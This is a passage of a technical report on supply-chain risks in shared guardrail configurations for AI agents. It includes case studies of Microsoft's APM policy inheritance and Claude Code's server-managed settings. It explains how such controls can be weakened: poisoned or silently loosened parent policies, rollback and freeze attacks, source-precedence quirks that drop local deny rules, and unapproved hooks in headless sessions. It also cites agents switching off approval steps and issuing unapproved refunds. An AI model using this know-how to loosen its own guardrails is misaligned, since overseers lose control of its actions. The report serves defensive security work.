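# Supply chain risks in shared and remotely fetched guardrail configurations for AI agents

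## How an agent comes to run on safety rules written elsewhere

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a task and carries it out with tools that run commands, edit files, send messages or move money. Because a wrong action can do serious damage, developers set limits on the model. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts these limits among an agent's core components and lists four kinds: explicit constraints, tool permissions, software that checks actions, and channels through which a human can approve a step or take over. The file or settings that hold these limits are the agent's guardrail configuration.

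Many organisations take that file from upstream, meaning from another person, repository or server, instead of writing it themselves. The upstream source may be a parent policy at a web address, a vendor's settings service, a template on GitHub, or a registry (a catalogue of policies that can be installed by name). Whoever controls the upstream copy can influence what every dependent agent may do. Software engineers have long dealt with this supply chain problem in code libraries, but there is little research on it for agents. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) sorted 116 papers by the part of the system under attack and by how slowly the attack unfolds. Only 9 of the 144 resulting entries concerned slow-acting attacks on coordination between agents, on the surrounding ecosystem of tools and suppliers, or on governance. Chu did the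 sorting alone, so the exact count is uncertain, but the research gap is large.

### Why organisations share policies

One reason to use rules written elsewhere is that few agent developers know health-privacy law or government security standards well enough to turn them into rules. Microsoft's *ADR 0029* (2026), a design proposal for the company's Agent Governance Toolkit (software that checks agents' actions against written policies), describes compliance specialists who want to publish such rules the way programmers publish packages. It also describes company platform teams that want to issue one baseline for every agent in the organisation, with the option of rolling back. A shared baseline keeps policies consistent, whereas copies kept by separate teams will soon diverge.

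Fast updates matter most when attacks are new. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a system in which all agents check one central blocklist of attack patterns. When an attack on one agent reveals a new pattern, the others are protected from it as soon as somebody adds it to the list. A mistaken or hostile edit to the list would reach every agent just as quickly.

### What a guardrail configuration contains

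Here is a short invented policy for a retailer's customer-support agent:

```
name: support-refunds
version: 1.2.0
rules:
  - allow:        look_up_order, issue_refund
  - deny:         export_customer_records
  - ask a human:  issue_refund, if amount > 500
default: deny
```

Each rule pairs a condition with an action, as in Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine*. Under this policy, the agent can look up an order and issue a $200 refund on its own, but a $1,200 refund needs a person's approval. The agent cannot export the customer database at all, and the last line denies any tool the policy doesn't list. Changing "deny" to "allow" in that line would let the agent use every unlisted tool.

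The $1,200 refund matches two rules, the one that allows refunds and the one that requires a human, so the software needs an order of precedence. Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, checks deny rules, then ask rules, then allow rules, and a narrow allow rule cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule. By default, the toolkit in Microsoft's *Tutorial 01 — Policy Engine* applies the matching rule with the highest priority number, whatever its action. It also offers other methods, including one in which any matching deny rule overrides the others. The same rules can therefore permit different actions under different software.

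### Rules that software enforces and rules that a model reads

A limit can reach an agent in two forms. Software outside the model may compare each proposed action with the policy and block any it forbids. Or the developer may write the limit into text that the model reads at the start of a session, such as a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in the project folder. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code itself enforces permission rules, while instructions in CLAUDE.md only shape what the model tries to do. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls a rule in a prompt a "Pretty Please" request.

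Models vary widely in how often they follow instructions in their context files. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested one instruction, added to the context files of 86 programming tasks, which told agents to put a set comment under the first line of every function they added or modified. Depending on the wording, Claude Opus 5 complied in 64% to 78% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 17% to 72%, while two open-weight models never exceeded 21%. These percentages do not carry over directly to safety limits, because a model might follow a refund rule more reliably than a rule about comments. The sensitivity to wording is more worrying. Sonnet 5 complied most often with a direct instruction and least often with a "never ... without" version of the same rule. The study tried only one sentence per style, but if the effect is general, an upstream editor could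 change how agents behave just by rephrasing a rule.

*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports a test closer to the invented policy. A customer asks a support agent for a $1,200 refund, which the agent should escalate because its limit is $500. In two set-ups without a software limit, agents did so in 57 and 54 of 60 trials, but nothing would have stopped them from paying the full amount. In the set-up with a software limit, the software blocked one attempt, and no refund above $500 went through. Agents in that set-up still wrongly paid a partial refund of exactly $500 in nine trials, without the customer having accepted it.

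Enforcement therefore caps the damage at the number set in the file, but the software will apply that number even if it is wrong. Agents usually mix both forms, and Microsoft describes agent security as scattered across system prompts, application code, content classifiers and policy engines.

### From the author to the running agent

Suppose a compliance specialist writes the refund policy and a colleague reviews it. Either can make a mistake, and anyone with permission to edit can deliberately insert a harmful change. SLSA, an industry specification for protecting software between its source and its users, cites a case in which a contractor with access to the repository of SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency project, pushed a change that redirected funds to the contractor. SLSA suggests that a second reviewer could have caught it. A bad value is harder to spot in an expected edit, at least when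 an AI agent makes the edit. *HarnessRisk* (2026), a benchmark of agent safety, found consistently high attack success on configuration tasks where the hostile instruction altered a single field, such as by switching off an approval step.

The specialist then stores the policy in a repository or publishes it to a registry, where administrators or anyone who steals their credentials can replace it. Attackers have tampered with ordinary software in similar ways. In one attack, they broke into the PHP project's code server and added two malicious changes. In another, they used leaked credentials to replace a file that customers of Codecov, a code-testing service, downloaded directly. On a registry, a stranger can also publish a different policy under a confusingly similar name.

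The agent next downloads the rules file, either at installation, at start-up or on a timer. The operator of the server or of a mirror can substitute another file, as can an attacker who intercepts the connection. How soon the change takes effect depends on the software. Open Policy Agent, an established general-purpose policy engine, can poll a remote server, load new policies without a restart and enforce them immediately. In such a system, an upstream edit can change an agent's permissions while it is running, without any action by anyone downstream.

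The software may keep a copy of the rules on disk, where anyone with write access to the machine could change it. When Microsoft wrote its proposal in May 2026, the toolkit loaded any policy file on disk that parsed as valid YAML, a common format for settings, without checking its publisher or content. Agents that edit files could also change the copy, and *ActPlane* (2026) observes that agents increasingly maintain their own instruction files.

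Local rules are then added to the downloaded ones. In Microsoft's tutorial, company, team and agent rules go into one list and the rule with the highest priority applies, so a team could override a company deny rule by giving its own allow rule a higher priority number. A tighten-only merge prevents this by letting the inheriting policy add restrictions but not remove its parent's. It does not protect against changes that loosen the parent policy itself.

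People can change the rules even at the point of enforcement. A Claude Code user who answers a prompt about a command with "don't ask again" saves a new allow rule to the project's local settings. Whoever updates the enforcement software can also change how it interprets an unchanged file. Security designs often assume that this whole process is secure. *QuadSentinel* (2025), a guard for multi-agent systems, assumes an adversary who can control messages, web text and tool outputs but cannot alter the guard's configuration. It gives signing and a start-up check as an example of how to ensure this.

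### Four kinds of failure

Policy poisoning means deliberately changing a shared guardrail configuration to weaken or misuse it, which affects everyone who loads it. An attacker could raise a retailer's refund limit, for example, or add a deny rule that blocks a tool the retailer depends on. A reviewer who looks only for loosened rules could miss the added deny rule.

An upstream rule can change silently without an attack. An honest maintainer whose own customers buy expensive furniture might raise the limit to $5,000 and publish the result under the old version number, 1.2.0. Downstream users would then get a different rule under the same name and version. Checking who made the edit would not help them, because the maintainer was authorized to make it.

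A policy can also fail to arrive or arrive out of date. SLSA gives the example of Mimemagic, a package whose producer removed it from its repository without warning, and notes that network faults can temporarily have the same effect. The Update Framework's *Security*, a page of design principles for software updates, describes two attacks that leave a client with old files. In a rollback attack, the attacker serves a file older than one the client has already received. In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps serving the file the client already has, so the client does not detect newer ones. An agent with a frozen blocklist would lack every attack pattern added since, even though the blocklist is authentic.

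The remaining danger is that the policy file, or the program that reads it, runs hostile code. A policy file can do this because software has to unpack and interpret it. Microsoft's proposal therefore calls for rejecting archives whose entries point outside their folder, refusing unsafe YAML tags, and limiting file sizes and the time spent on text patterns. Policy engines are also packages that someone installs from a registry. If an attacker alters the package, the attacker's code can run with the agent's access before the engine evaluates any rules, so the harm can exceed what the policy would have allowed.

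### One file, many agents

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) gives the clearest example of the risk that sharing adds. All of a company's agents use one central configuration for NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit. The configuration requires a manager's approval for refunds above $500. An attacker with access to the file raises that threshold to $50,000, and every agent that uses it starts paying refunds up to the new limit without approval.

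This scenario is hypothetical. The three produced their catalogue of threats with the help of a generative model, and a certified specialist in agent systems reviewed the results for plausibility. The example doesn't show how often such tampering happens, but its mechanism is sound. If each agent had its own file, an attacker would have to alter the files one by one, and an altered agent would behave differently from the rest. When agents share a file, one change affects them all, so monitoring that compares agents with each other finds no outlier. Nguyen and colleagues add that the uniform behaviour looks like a legitimate configuration update. Having a second agent review the first agent's refunds doesn't help either if both take their threshold from the same source.

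Controls set separately from the agent's policy would still work. A payment system with its own cap would block a $40,000 refund even if the agent's policy allowed it, and an alarm on total daily refunds would go off. A typo that added two zeros during a routine edit would do the same damage as the attack and require the same controls.

### Hashes, pins, lockfiles, signatures and failed checks

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's bytes. If the retailer recorded the hash 7e1a...c4 for its policy last week and today's download has the hash b0b0...ff, the content has changed, even if the name and version label have not. The retailer can't tell from the hashes whether the change is an improvement.

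Pinning a policy means accepting only one exact version of it, for example by loading support-refunds only if its hash is 7e1a...c4. Pinning to the label 1.2.0 is weaker because someone upstream may be able to attach that label to new content. If the pinned version was sound, a hash pin blocks both the attacker's 50,000 and the furniture seller's 5,000. It also blocks urgent fixes until someone updates the pin, so the retailer loses some of the speed that made sharing attractive.

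A lockfile lists the exact versions and hashes that an installation accepted. If the refund policy builds on a separate spending-cap policy, the lockfile has an entry for each, so a change to the less visible spending-cap policy also causes a mismatch. In Microsoft's proposed system of signed policy bundles, the loader rejects anything whose hash differs from the one in the lockfile.

A signature is cryptographic evidence that the holder of a given key or identity approved exactly these bytes. If a mirror raises the refund limit in transit, the signature no longer matches and the check fails. But the check passes if the compliance specialist mistakenly signs a file that sets the limit to 50,000, or if a thief signs that file with the specialist's stolen key. For this reason, The Update Framework recommends requiring signatures from several keys and being able to replace a compromised key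 quickly. Some software makes the check optional, such as Open Policy Agent, which lets operators omit the signing field.

Any of these checks can fail for innocent reasons, so the designer must decide what the agent does when one fails. Suppose the policy server is down when the support agent starts work in the morning. If the agent fails open, it runs without the policy and may refund any amount; if it fails closed, it issues no refunds until the policy loads, and customers wait. Microsoft's proposal requires failing closed after any error in fetching or verification. Open Policy Agent can instead try to load the last copy it saved, then fetch the latest one when the connection returns. That keeps the $500 limit in force through an outage, though the rules may be out of date. A morning's delay does little harm at a refund desk, but an agent that watches a network for intruders leaves the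 network less protected when it stops.

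## Inherited policy files in Microsoft's Agent Package Manager

Microsoft's Agent Package Manager (APM) is an open-source tool that installs instructions and tools for coding agents. An organisation can restrict those installations with a policy file that all its projects inherit, and that file can itself inherit from a higher-level one. Microsoft has published exact rules for combining the files, and they amount to a tighten-only merge. This makes APM a useful example of which risks such a merge prevents and which it doesn't.

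### What APM installs and what the policy controls

A developer lists what an agent needs in a file called apm.yml and runs one install command. The list can include instructions, prompts, skills (guides to particular tasks), hooks (commands that run at set points in the agent's work) and MCP servers (programs that offer tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol). According to Microsoft's *APM*, the tool fetches these packages and their dependencies from GitHub or another code host, then sets them up for Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and several other agents. It records the result in a lockfile.

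A security team can use the policy file, apm-policy.yml, to allow or deny sources of packages and MCP servers, require certain packages in every project, and limit how many levels of dependencies a package may have. If a project breaks a rule, the "enforcement" setting determines whether APM stops the installation ("block") or prints a warning and continues ("warn"). The default is "warn", so a new policy doesn't stop any installation until someone changes the setting to "block".

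APM's policy governs which packages reach the agent. Unlike a rule such as a $500 refund limit, it does not restrict what the agent does with them. But the packages include the agent's tools and the instructions its model reads, so a looser installation policy can lead to a less restricted agent. The allow and deny lists also match names, not content. *Governance*, Microsoft's guide for large organisations, explains that APM scans packages for hidden characters but does not judge whether their instructions are safe. If an attacker takes over a source on the allow list, a harmful new package version from that source still satisfies the policy.

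### How a project finds its policy

APM determines which policy applies from the project's git remote, the online repository that the developer's copy is linked to. For a project at github.com/contoso/web-app (Contoso is Microsoft's fictional example company), it fetches apm-policy.yml from Contoso's .github repository, with no configuration needed in the project. Microsoft's *Get Started with apm-policy.yml* explains that committing this one file applies the policy to every Contoso project at the next installation. Anyone who can change the file can therefore change the policy for all of those projects.

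The automatic search works only on GitHub, so it finds no policy for projects on GitLab or Azure DevOps, and installation goes ahead without one. Microsoft advises teams on those platforms to name a policy explicitly in continuous integration (CI), the automated checks that run on each proposed code change.

A policy can name a parent in its "extends" field. Microsoft's *apm-policy.yml schema* lists three forms this can take: "org" for the organisation's own policy, an owner and repository name, or an https address. The parent can have its own parent, up to five levels, and APM rejects circular chains. A large company might use the four levels listed in Microsoft's *Policy Files*: enterprise hub, organisation, team and single repository.

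APM requires every parent policy to be on the same host as the policy at the bottom of the chain. If a policy on github.com names a parent on another server, APM rejects the parent before fetching anything. Microsoft presents this rule as protection against leaking credentials, and it also keeps an unknown server from supplying the parent. But many unrelated organisations publish on github.com, and the rule doesn't restrict which of them Contoso can name as a parent. If the parent belongs to a business partner, Contoso depends on how well that partner secures its repository.

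None of the three ways of naming a parent policy can include a hash. When a parent is named by owner and repository, APM fetches whatever file is there at the time. Microsoft's *Debugging policy failures* shows a sample chain in which a parent has the version label "v3", but the schema page doesn't list that form. Even if APM accepts the label, it pins the file less securely than a hash would.

### Three layers merged into one

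APM merges the policy files in a chain field by field. It keeps only the allow-list entries that appear in both parent and child, and it combines their deny lists and their lists of required packages. It uses the stricter enforcement setting and the lower limit on dependency depth.

If a policy omits its allow list, the other layer's list applies unchanged, because Microsoft treats the omission as "no opinion". Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about an allow list that is present but empty. Such a list permits nothing according to the schema page, but everything that no rule denies according to the *Policy Reference*. A team should therefore test an empty list before relying on it.

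Microsoft works through an example with three layers. An enterprise hub publishes a broad baseline, Contoso extends it, and the web-app project sits at the bottom. The project adds no rules of its own. It only pins the hash of Contoso's policy and tells APM to stop if the policy cannot be fetched. The other two layers combine as follows:

| Setting | Enterprise hub | Contoso | Effective policy for web-app |
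|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | warn | block | block |
| Allowed packages | `microsoft/*`, `contoso/*`, `partner-corp/*` | no list | `microsoft/*`, `contoso/*`, `partner-corp/*` |
| Denied packages | none | `untrusted-org/*` | `untrusted-org/*` |
| Allowed MCP servers | `microsoft/*` | no list | `microsoft/*` |
| Ways to connect to MCP servers | stdio (local program), http (network) | stdio | stdio |
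| MCP servers defined in the project itself | not set | deny | deny |

A developer on web-app can install a package from partner-corp but not one from an unlisted organisation. If someone tried to lower the project's enforcement to "warn", APM would keep Contoso's "block".

Contoso's deny rule currently has no effect because the hub's allow list doesn't include untrusted-org, so APM would block that organization's packages anyway. The rule would matter if the hub changed its list to allow untrusted-org.

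### When the parent becomes looser

A short formula shows who can change what. Let A be an allow list and D a deny list. The packages that Contoso's projects may install are

```
(A_hub ∩ A_contoso) − (D_hub ∪ D_contoso)
```

where a missing allow list counts as all packages. Contoso can only shrink the set that the hub permits. The hub can enlarge the set, up to whatever Contoso's own lists permit. As Contoso has no allow list, its only limit on the hub is the deny rule against untrusted-org.

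If the hub's administrators add `new-vendor/*` to their allow list, Contoso's projects can install new-vendor's packages as soon as APM refreshes its copy of the policy, even though nobody at Contoso has edited anything. This doesn't break any merge rule, because APM compares the child with the current parent and has no record of how strict the parent was before.

Removing a rule has a similar effect. If the hub also denied `partner-corp/legacy-*` because nobody maintains those packages, an administrator might delete that line while tidying the file. The hub would still allow `partner-corp/*`, so the old packages would become installable everywhere below it. Deleting the hub's whole package allow list would do more damage, because no layer would then restrict package sources, and Contoso's projects could install from anyone except untrusted-org. A reviewer might mistake that edit for a clean-up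 because it only removes lines.

Restrictions that Contoso wrote itself still apply after any of these changes. If the hub allowed `untrusted-org/*`, Contoso's deny rule would still block it, and Contoso's "block" setting holds whatever the hub's setting is. Inherited restrictions can weaken when the parent policy changes. In another of Microsoft's examples, a payments team's policy doesn't set enforcement and inherits "block" from its parent. If the parent changed back to "warn", the team's projects would start installing forbidden packages with only a warning.

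The tighten-only rule gives administrators a reason to loosen the parent policy. Microsoft's *Pilot a New Policy* notes that APM has no waivers, and that the way to exempt one project from a parent's rule is to relax the rule in the parent. Microsoft suggests narrowing the deny pattern or allowing one specific package, which keeps the exception small, but the exception still applies to every project under that parent.

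Contoso's best protection is an allow list of its own. If it copied the hub's three entries into its own file, a later `new-vendor/*` in the hub would have no effect, because Contoso's list lacks it. But someone would then have to add every legitimate new source to both files. A reasonable compromise is to copy the rules whose loss would do serious harm, such as those on MCP servers, and inherit the rest.

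A parent policy can also cause problems by becoming stricter. New rules apply to packages that projects already use, so Microsoft warns that switching straight to "block" will make every project with an existing violation fail its next automated check. APM also counts adding a required package as tightening, although this makes every project install the package, which may contain new instructions for its agents. The hub can choose to have the policy's version of the package override the project's. If Contoso had an allow list that omitted the package, the list would keep it out, but no project could satisfy both rules, and installations would stop.

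### What the hash pin covers

The web-app project records the SHA-256 hash of the policy it expects. A mismatch stops the installation, even if the project otherwise lets installations continue after a failed fetch. Microsoft describes this pin as a defence against tampering by a mirror and upstream changes that nobody downstream has approved. It tells on-call staff to treat a mismatch as suspected tampering and examine the policy's history. APM's preview mode doesn't report a mismatch as a failure, so a team has to test the pin with a real installation or the automated audit.

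It is unclear whether the pin protects against a changed parent. Microsoft describes it as applying to the fetched policy file, which is Contoso's in the three-layer example. Neither the governance guide nor the schema page states whether APM also hashes the parents or the merged result. Contoso's file contains only the hub's name, so if APM hashes that file alone, the hub can add `new-vendor/*` without changing the hash. The pin check would pass, and the looser rule would reach web-app.

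Until Microsoft documents this, it is safer to assume that parents are unpinned. A team can test this by pinning a child policy in a trial organisation, loosening its parent and reinstalling with a fresh fetch. It can also avoid the question by copying the merged rules into one file that extends nothing and pinning that file, but it would then receive the hub's improvements only when somebody copied them across.

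APM offers stricter version controls for packages than for parent policies. Microsoft's *Governance on the consumer ramp* describes an optional rule that makes projects limit the versions of every package they list, so they can't follow a branch or accept newer releases without limit. The schema page lists no such rule for "extends".

Pins also become harder to maintain as the number of repositories grows. Microsoft's guide addresses organisations with as many as 400 repositories. If each of them pinned the policy, any edit to it, even a corrected typo in a comment, would stop installations in all 400 until someone updated the pins. A program could update them, but accepting each new hash without review would remove the protection.

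### When APM cannot fetch or read a policy

APM keeps a local copy of the policy and uses it for one hour without looking for a newer one. After that it tries to refresh the copy. What happens when something goes wrong depends on the age of the copy and the kind of failure:

| Situation | Default behaviour | Setting that makes APM stop instead |
|---|---|---|
| Refresh fails, copy is between one hour and seven days old | Warns and uses the old copy | `fetch_failure: block` in the policy |
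| Fetch fails, no copy from the last seven days | Warns and installs without a policy | `fetch_failure_default: block` in the project's apm.yml |
| The policy file is malformed | Fails open | `fetch_failure_default: block` in the project's apm.yml |
| The hash does not match the pin | Stops | None needed |
| A parent is on another host, or the chain loops | Stops | None needed |

Because the parent policy is cached for an hour, loosening it can affect a busy project within about an hour, and a correction can take about as long to arrive. For CI, Microsoft's *Enforce in CI* recommends fetching the policy again on every run so that an old copy doesn't hide a change made the same day. Fetching it each time makes both corrections and mistakes take effect sooner.

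APM has two settings for failed fetches because it cannot read instructions from a policy it never received. The setting in the policy works only when APM has a saved copy. For a first fetch, the setting has to be in the project, so a security team cannot make all its projects fail closed by editing the central file alone. The policy's setting is also an exception to the tighten-only merge. A child's value replaces its parent's, so "warn" in a child policy overrides "block" in its parent.

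Microsoft explains the default of failing open with the example of a developer on unreliable hotel WiFi, who should not be blocked from installing packages by a brief network fault. It acknowledges the drawback and tells organisations with strict compliance needs to choose failing closed, together with a hash pin and a CI system that is normally online.

The hotel example is a good argument for using an old copy of the policy, but a weaker one for installing with no policy. A developer who fetched the policy within the past week has a copy that keeps the rules in force during the fault. The default of continuing without rules matters mainly on machines with no recent copy, including many CI machines. APM stores the copy in the project's folder, so a machine that starts each job from a fresh download of the code has no copy unless someone has saved one there. CI is a bad place to lose the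 policy because it is supposed to catch what developers' own machines miss.

A total network failure would often block the packages as well as the policy, which limits the danger. The danger is greater when only the policy request fails. This could happen at companies that route package downloads through an internal server and block other outside connections, because APM still fetches the policy through GitHub. Microsoft tells these companies to audit against a locally stored policy file and not to rely on the check at installation.

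Failing open is harder to justify when the policy file is malformed than when the network fails. A network fault usually passes and affects one person or office, while a misplaced character in the central policy affects every project that fetches it until someone corrects the file. Failing closed would also have a drawback here, because one typo could stop installations across the whole organisation, including urgent security fixes. Keeping the last valid policy would avoid both problems, as long as APM displayed a warning prominent enough for someone to notice and repair the file.

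For most organisations, it makes sense to let developers' machines use an old copy of the policy for a few days but make CI fail closed. Microsoft's *apm policy* describes a status command that can fail a CI job when APM finds no usable policy.

### Published limits of the guarantee

Microsoft publishes a useful and unusual list of known gaps in APM, but the list appears to describe an older version. It includes six baseline checks and sixteen policy checks, while Microsoft's *Governance Overview* lists eight and seventeen. The current release, 0.35.1, dates from November 2026, so Microsoft may have closed some of the gaps since writing the list.

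One gap has partly closed. According to the list, APM records a hash for every file it installs but never compares the files with those hashes again, so it would miss a later edit to an agent's instructions. Microsoft's *Drift Detection* now describes an audit that makes this comparison. But if a CI job reinstalls the packages before the audit, as Microsoft's standard GitHub job does, APM overwrites the altered files with clean copies and the audit finds nothing wrong. The altered files remain in the proposed change, and a reviewer could still merge them. Teams worried about tampering should use the other set-up Microsoft documents, which audits the files as they are.

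The list also includes three settings that APM reads but does not enforce. One sets how long to keep the local copy of a policy, but APM always uses one hour. Another covers whether to trust MCP servers that come with a package's own dependencies, though a command-line option controls this instead. The third limits the types of content that packages may contain, but no check enforces it, so a company that permits only skills and prompts might wrongly believe it has blocked everything else. The schema page presents all three as ordinary settings, so a team that depends on one should test it on the release it runs.

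APM applies the policy only during installation and the audit. If Contoso discovers a malicious package and denies it, the next installation will fail, but copies already on developers' machines will remain, and agents can keep reading them until someone removes them.

APM also does not produce a signed record that its checks ran. To confirm that a project passed the policy check, an auditor has to rely on GitHub's logs and on the rule that made the check compulsory. Policies are also unsigned. Microsoft's *OpenAPM v0.1*, a draft specification of APM's file formats, leaves publisher identity, signatures and attestations to the next version, so a project has no cryptographic evidence that Contoso's security team approved a policy. An attacker who steals an account that can change the central file can merge a weaker version, and unpinned projects will accept it. The APM program itself is better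 protected, because PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, publishes a provenance attestation for it, a signed statement of where the file came from.

### Reviewing changes to the central file

Shared policies are not signed, so their safety depends on who can edit them and how carefully others review the edits. Microsoft leaves these controls to the organisation. It recommends that a named security team approve every change and that, in companies with strict separation of duties, approvers and authors be different people. It also recommends waiting 24 to 72 hours before merging a policy change, and calls this wait "the single most important thing you can add".

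Waiting a day or more before an edit enters the central policy file gives someone time to ask why the allow list has grown or a deny rule has disappeared. This matters because busy projects may pick up the edit within an hour of its entering the file. The wait would catch honest mistakes as well as attacks, provided that somebody reads the proposed change. An attacker with enough control over the repository to skip the review could also skip the wait.

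To introduce blocking across a large organisation, Microsoft suggests switching it on for 10% of repositories for a week, then half of them for another week, and then all of them. If that causes trouble, an administrator can return the whole organisation to warnings with one edit. Tightening gradually and loosening everywhere at once makes sense when the main worry is broken builds, but for supply chain security the loosening edit is the more dangerous one. A strict 72-hour wait, however, would delay emergency rollbacks as well as urgent new deny rules. An organisation could let a second approver waive the wait for urgent deny rules and for rollbacks to an earlier reviewed policy, and keep it for every other change.

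Contoso can impose such a wait only on its own file. The hub's owners decide how to review theirs, and Contoso may not hear about a change. APM's status command shows where the policy came from, which parents it extends, how old the local copy is and how many rules of each kind apply. It doesn't show the text of the rules, and the counts would stay the same if the hub replaced one allowed source with another. To notice that, Contoso would have to save the hub's file regularly and compare each version with the last.

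## Settings sent from the vendor's server in Claude Code

APM reads its policy when someone installs or audits packages. Claude Code can download new rules from Anthropic's server during a session, so a central edit can change what a running agent may do. These rules cover more than packages, including the commands the agent may run and the files it may read.

### How an administrator's edit reaches developers

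Anthropic offers server-managed settings to organisations on its Team and Enterprise plans. Someone with the role of Owner or Primary Owner writes the settings in a web console and saves them. A short policy could look like this:

```
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": ["Read(./.env)"],
    "disableBypassPermissionsMode": "disable"
  },
  "allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly": true
}
```

It blocks reads of `.env`, a file where programmers often keep passwords, and stops developers from turning off permission checks. The last setting makes Claude Code ignore permission rules written by developers or projects.

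Each copy of Claude Code fetches the settings at startup and every hour after that. It saves them on disk and applies most changes without a restart, though a few, such as a new default model, take effect only at the next launch.

Suppose an Owner deletes the `.env` rule by mistake and restores it 15 minutes later. If running sessions' hourly requests are evenly spread, about a quarter of them will fetch the faulty version and keep it until their next request an hour later. No developer has to approve the change. Developers could notice it by listing their permission rules, but would have little reason to look.

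The console warns an Owner about settings that don't match the published format, but it still saves them. Claude Code then checks them itself. According to Anthropic, it skips an invalid permission rule with a warning and applies the others, so a mistyped deny rule blocks nothing. If it cannot read a deny list, recent versions also withhold the allow rules that came with it. That is safer than APM's default of continuing without a policy it cannot parse.

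### When local restrictions stop applying

Managed settings override settings in a developer's own files, in the project and on the command line. For some security settings, a stricter local value still applies.

A company can also install managed settings directly on its computers, as a file in a system folder or through mobile device management (MDM), the software that IT departments use to configure staff machines. If a computer also receives settings from the server, the server's settings rank higher. By default, Claude Code uses the highest-ranked source that contains any policy setting and ignores most of what the others contain.

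This default can remove protections by accident. For example, a security team might use MDM to put thirty deny rules on every laptop while the server settings are empty. If an Owner then uses the console to add an announcement to Claude Code's opening screen, that one setting makes the server the chosen source under Anthropic's rules, and the thirty deny rules stop applying. Claude Code gives no warning, although its status command lists the skipped source. Anthropic's list of exemptions includes bans on particular MCP servers and certain locks on the sandbox (the barrier that limits which files and network addresses a command can reach), but not ordinary deny rules.

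An Owner can prevent this by setting `managedSourcesBehavior` to "merge", which combines the lists from all administrator sources and uses the strictest value of each lock. But Claude Code reads this setting only from the highest-ranked source, so the security team can't use MDM to protect its rules from the server. Most restrictions on the laptop stay in effect only while the server's settings are empty or set to merge, whereas a project in APM keeps its own deny rules whatever happens to the parent policy.

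### When the settings arrive late or not at all

Anthropic's *Configure server-managed settings* covers what happens when the network fails or someone alters the saved copy. The forced refresh in the last column is an optional setting that makes Claude Code wait for fresh settings at startup.

| Situation | Default behaviour | With forced refresh |
|---|---|---|
| First launch, slow connection | Waits up to five seconds if the developer is signing in, otherwise not at all, then starts without the server's rules until they arrive | Waits for the settings |
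| First launch, fetch fails | Warns and starts without the server's rules | Exits |
| Later launch, fetch fails | Warns and uses the saved copy | Exits |
| Someone has edited the saved copy | Uses the edited copy until a fetch succeeds | Waits for a fresh copy |
| Hourly refresh fails during a session | Continues the session | Continues the session |

Settings installed on the machine still apply when the server's settings are missing, so a basic local policy is a good safeguard for the first launch, even if the server's settings later replace it.

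An edit to the saved copy normally lasts only briefly, because Claude Code starts fetching the settings again in the background at every launch. During an outage, the edit lasts until the connection returns. Some edits could also interfere with the fetch. For example, an added proxy address could send the next request through a computer that returns false settings. To prevent this, Claude Code ignores saved proxy, certificate, server-address and login values until the server has confirmed them.

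A session left open for weeks can become outdated even if every hourly fetch succeeds. Some settings changes take effect only when Claude Code is next launched, and a minimum version rule doesn't end a session already running an older version.

Claude Code does not fetch the organisation's settings when a developer reaches the model through a cloud provider such as Amazon Bedrock. A CI job can also run without those settings if it uses an API key from the Claude Console, because that key belongs to a separate organisation in Anthropic's system. To apply them, the company has to give the job a token from the right organisation or install a settings file on the machine that runs it.

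### Blocking startup until a fetch succeeds

The option `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh` makes Claude Code fetch current settings before it starts a session and exit if it can't. Once the server delivers this option, Claude Code saves it with the other settings and applies it at later launches. A new machine has no saved copy, so the company has to set the option on that machine beforehand if it wants the first launch to exit when the fetch fails.

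With forced refresh, an attacker can't keep new sessions on old rules by blocking the request for new ones. But forced refresh doesn't check whether the new rules are safe. If someone uses an Owner's account to publish a harmful change, every new session has to load it, and developers can't fall back on the previous copy.

Anthropic warns that with forced refresh on, Claude Code won't start if `api.anthropic.com` is unreachable, and only the sign-in commands will work. A complete outage would stop work anyway, because sessions that fetch these settings connect to the model through the same address. Forced refresh is more disruptive when the model is available but the settings request fails.

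A faulty edit can also lock people out of Claude Code. If Claude Code cannot apply any setting in a new delivery, it normally keeps the previous copy, but it exits if forced refresh is on. One bad edit could therefore stop every new session in the company, much as faulty central updates to older security software have disabled many machines at once. Sessions already running would continue. An Owner can reduce this risk by testing each edit with Claude Code's diagnostic command, as Anthropic recommends.

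Anthropic can also require a developer to have the organisation's current settings, or a recent saved copy, at startup even if the customer hasn't chosen forced refresh. Forced refresh is stricter because it doesn't accept a saved copy. It makes most sense on machines where an agent could reach production systems or customer data. On other machines, a saved copy and a basic local policy cover most short outages.

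### Settings that can run commands

Server-managed settings can contain hooks. In one of Anthropic's examples, a hook runs an audit script on the developer's computer after every file edit. Other settings can redirect Claude Code's network traffic or name a program for it to run. Besides loosening the agent's rules, whoever controls the settings can therefore run code on developers' machines with the developers' own access, even if the agent does nothing wrong.

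For this reason, Claude Code displays an approval dialog in interactive sessions before it applies hooks, other settings that run programs, certain changes that weaken the sandbox, or environment variables such as proxy addresses. The dialog describes what the organisation wants to configure. If the developer refuses, Claude Code exits. The dialog appears again when the settings that need approval change.

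The dialog gives developers a chance to notice an unexpected command, but most can't tell whether the security team asked for a new audit script, and they can't use the tool if they refuse. A script can also change after approval. If the hook contains only the script's location, the script's content can change without changing the setting, so the dialog would not reappear.

Some sessions can't show the dialog, including automated runs, the chat panel of the VS Code extension and the Code tab of Anthropic's desktop app. Anthropic says Claude Code still applies the delivered settings in these sessions, but only for that run. A malicious hook could therefore run on a build server or in a developer's editor before anyone had approved it.

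The dialog also doesn't cover ordinary permission rules, so an Owner can delete a deny rule or add an allow rule without triggering it. It doesn't appear for a centrally delivered CLAUDE.md instruction file either. Anthropic dropped the dialog for this file in version 2.1.260 because the file contains text for the model, not commands for the software, and the model's actions still have to pass the permission checks. But an attacker who can edit the central settings could loosen those checks and change the instructions at the same time, and no developer would see a dialog.

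### The account, the server and the connection

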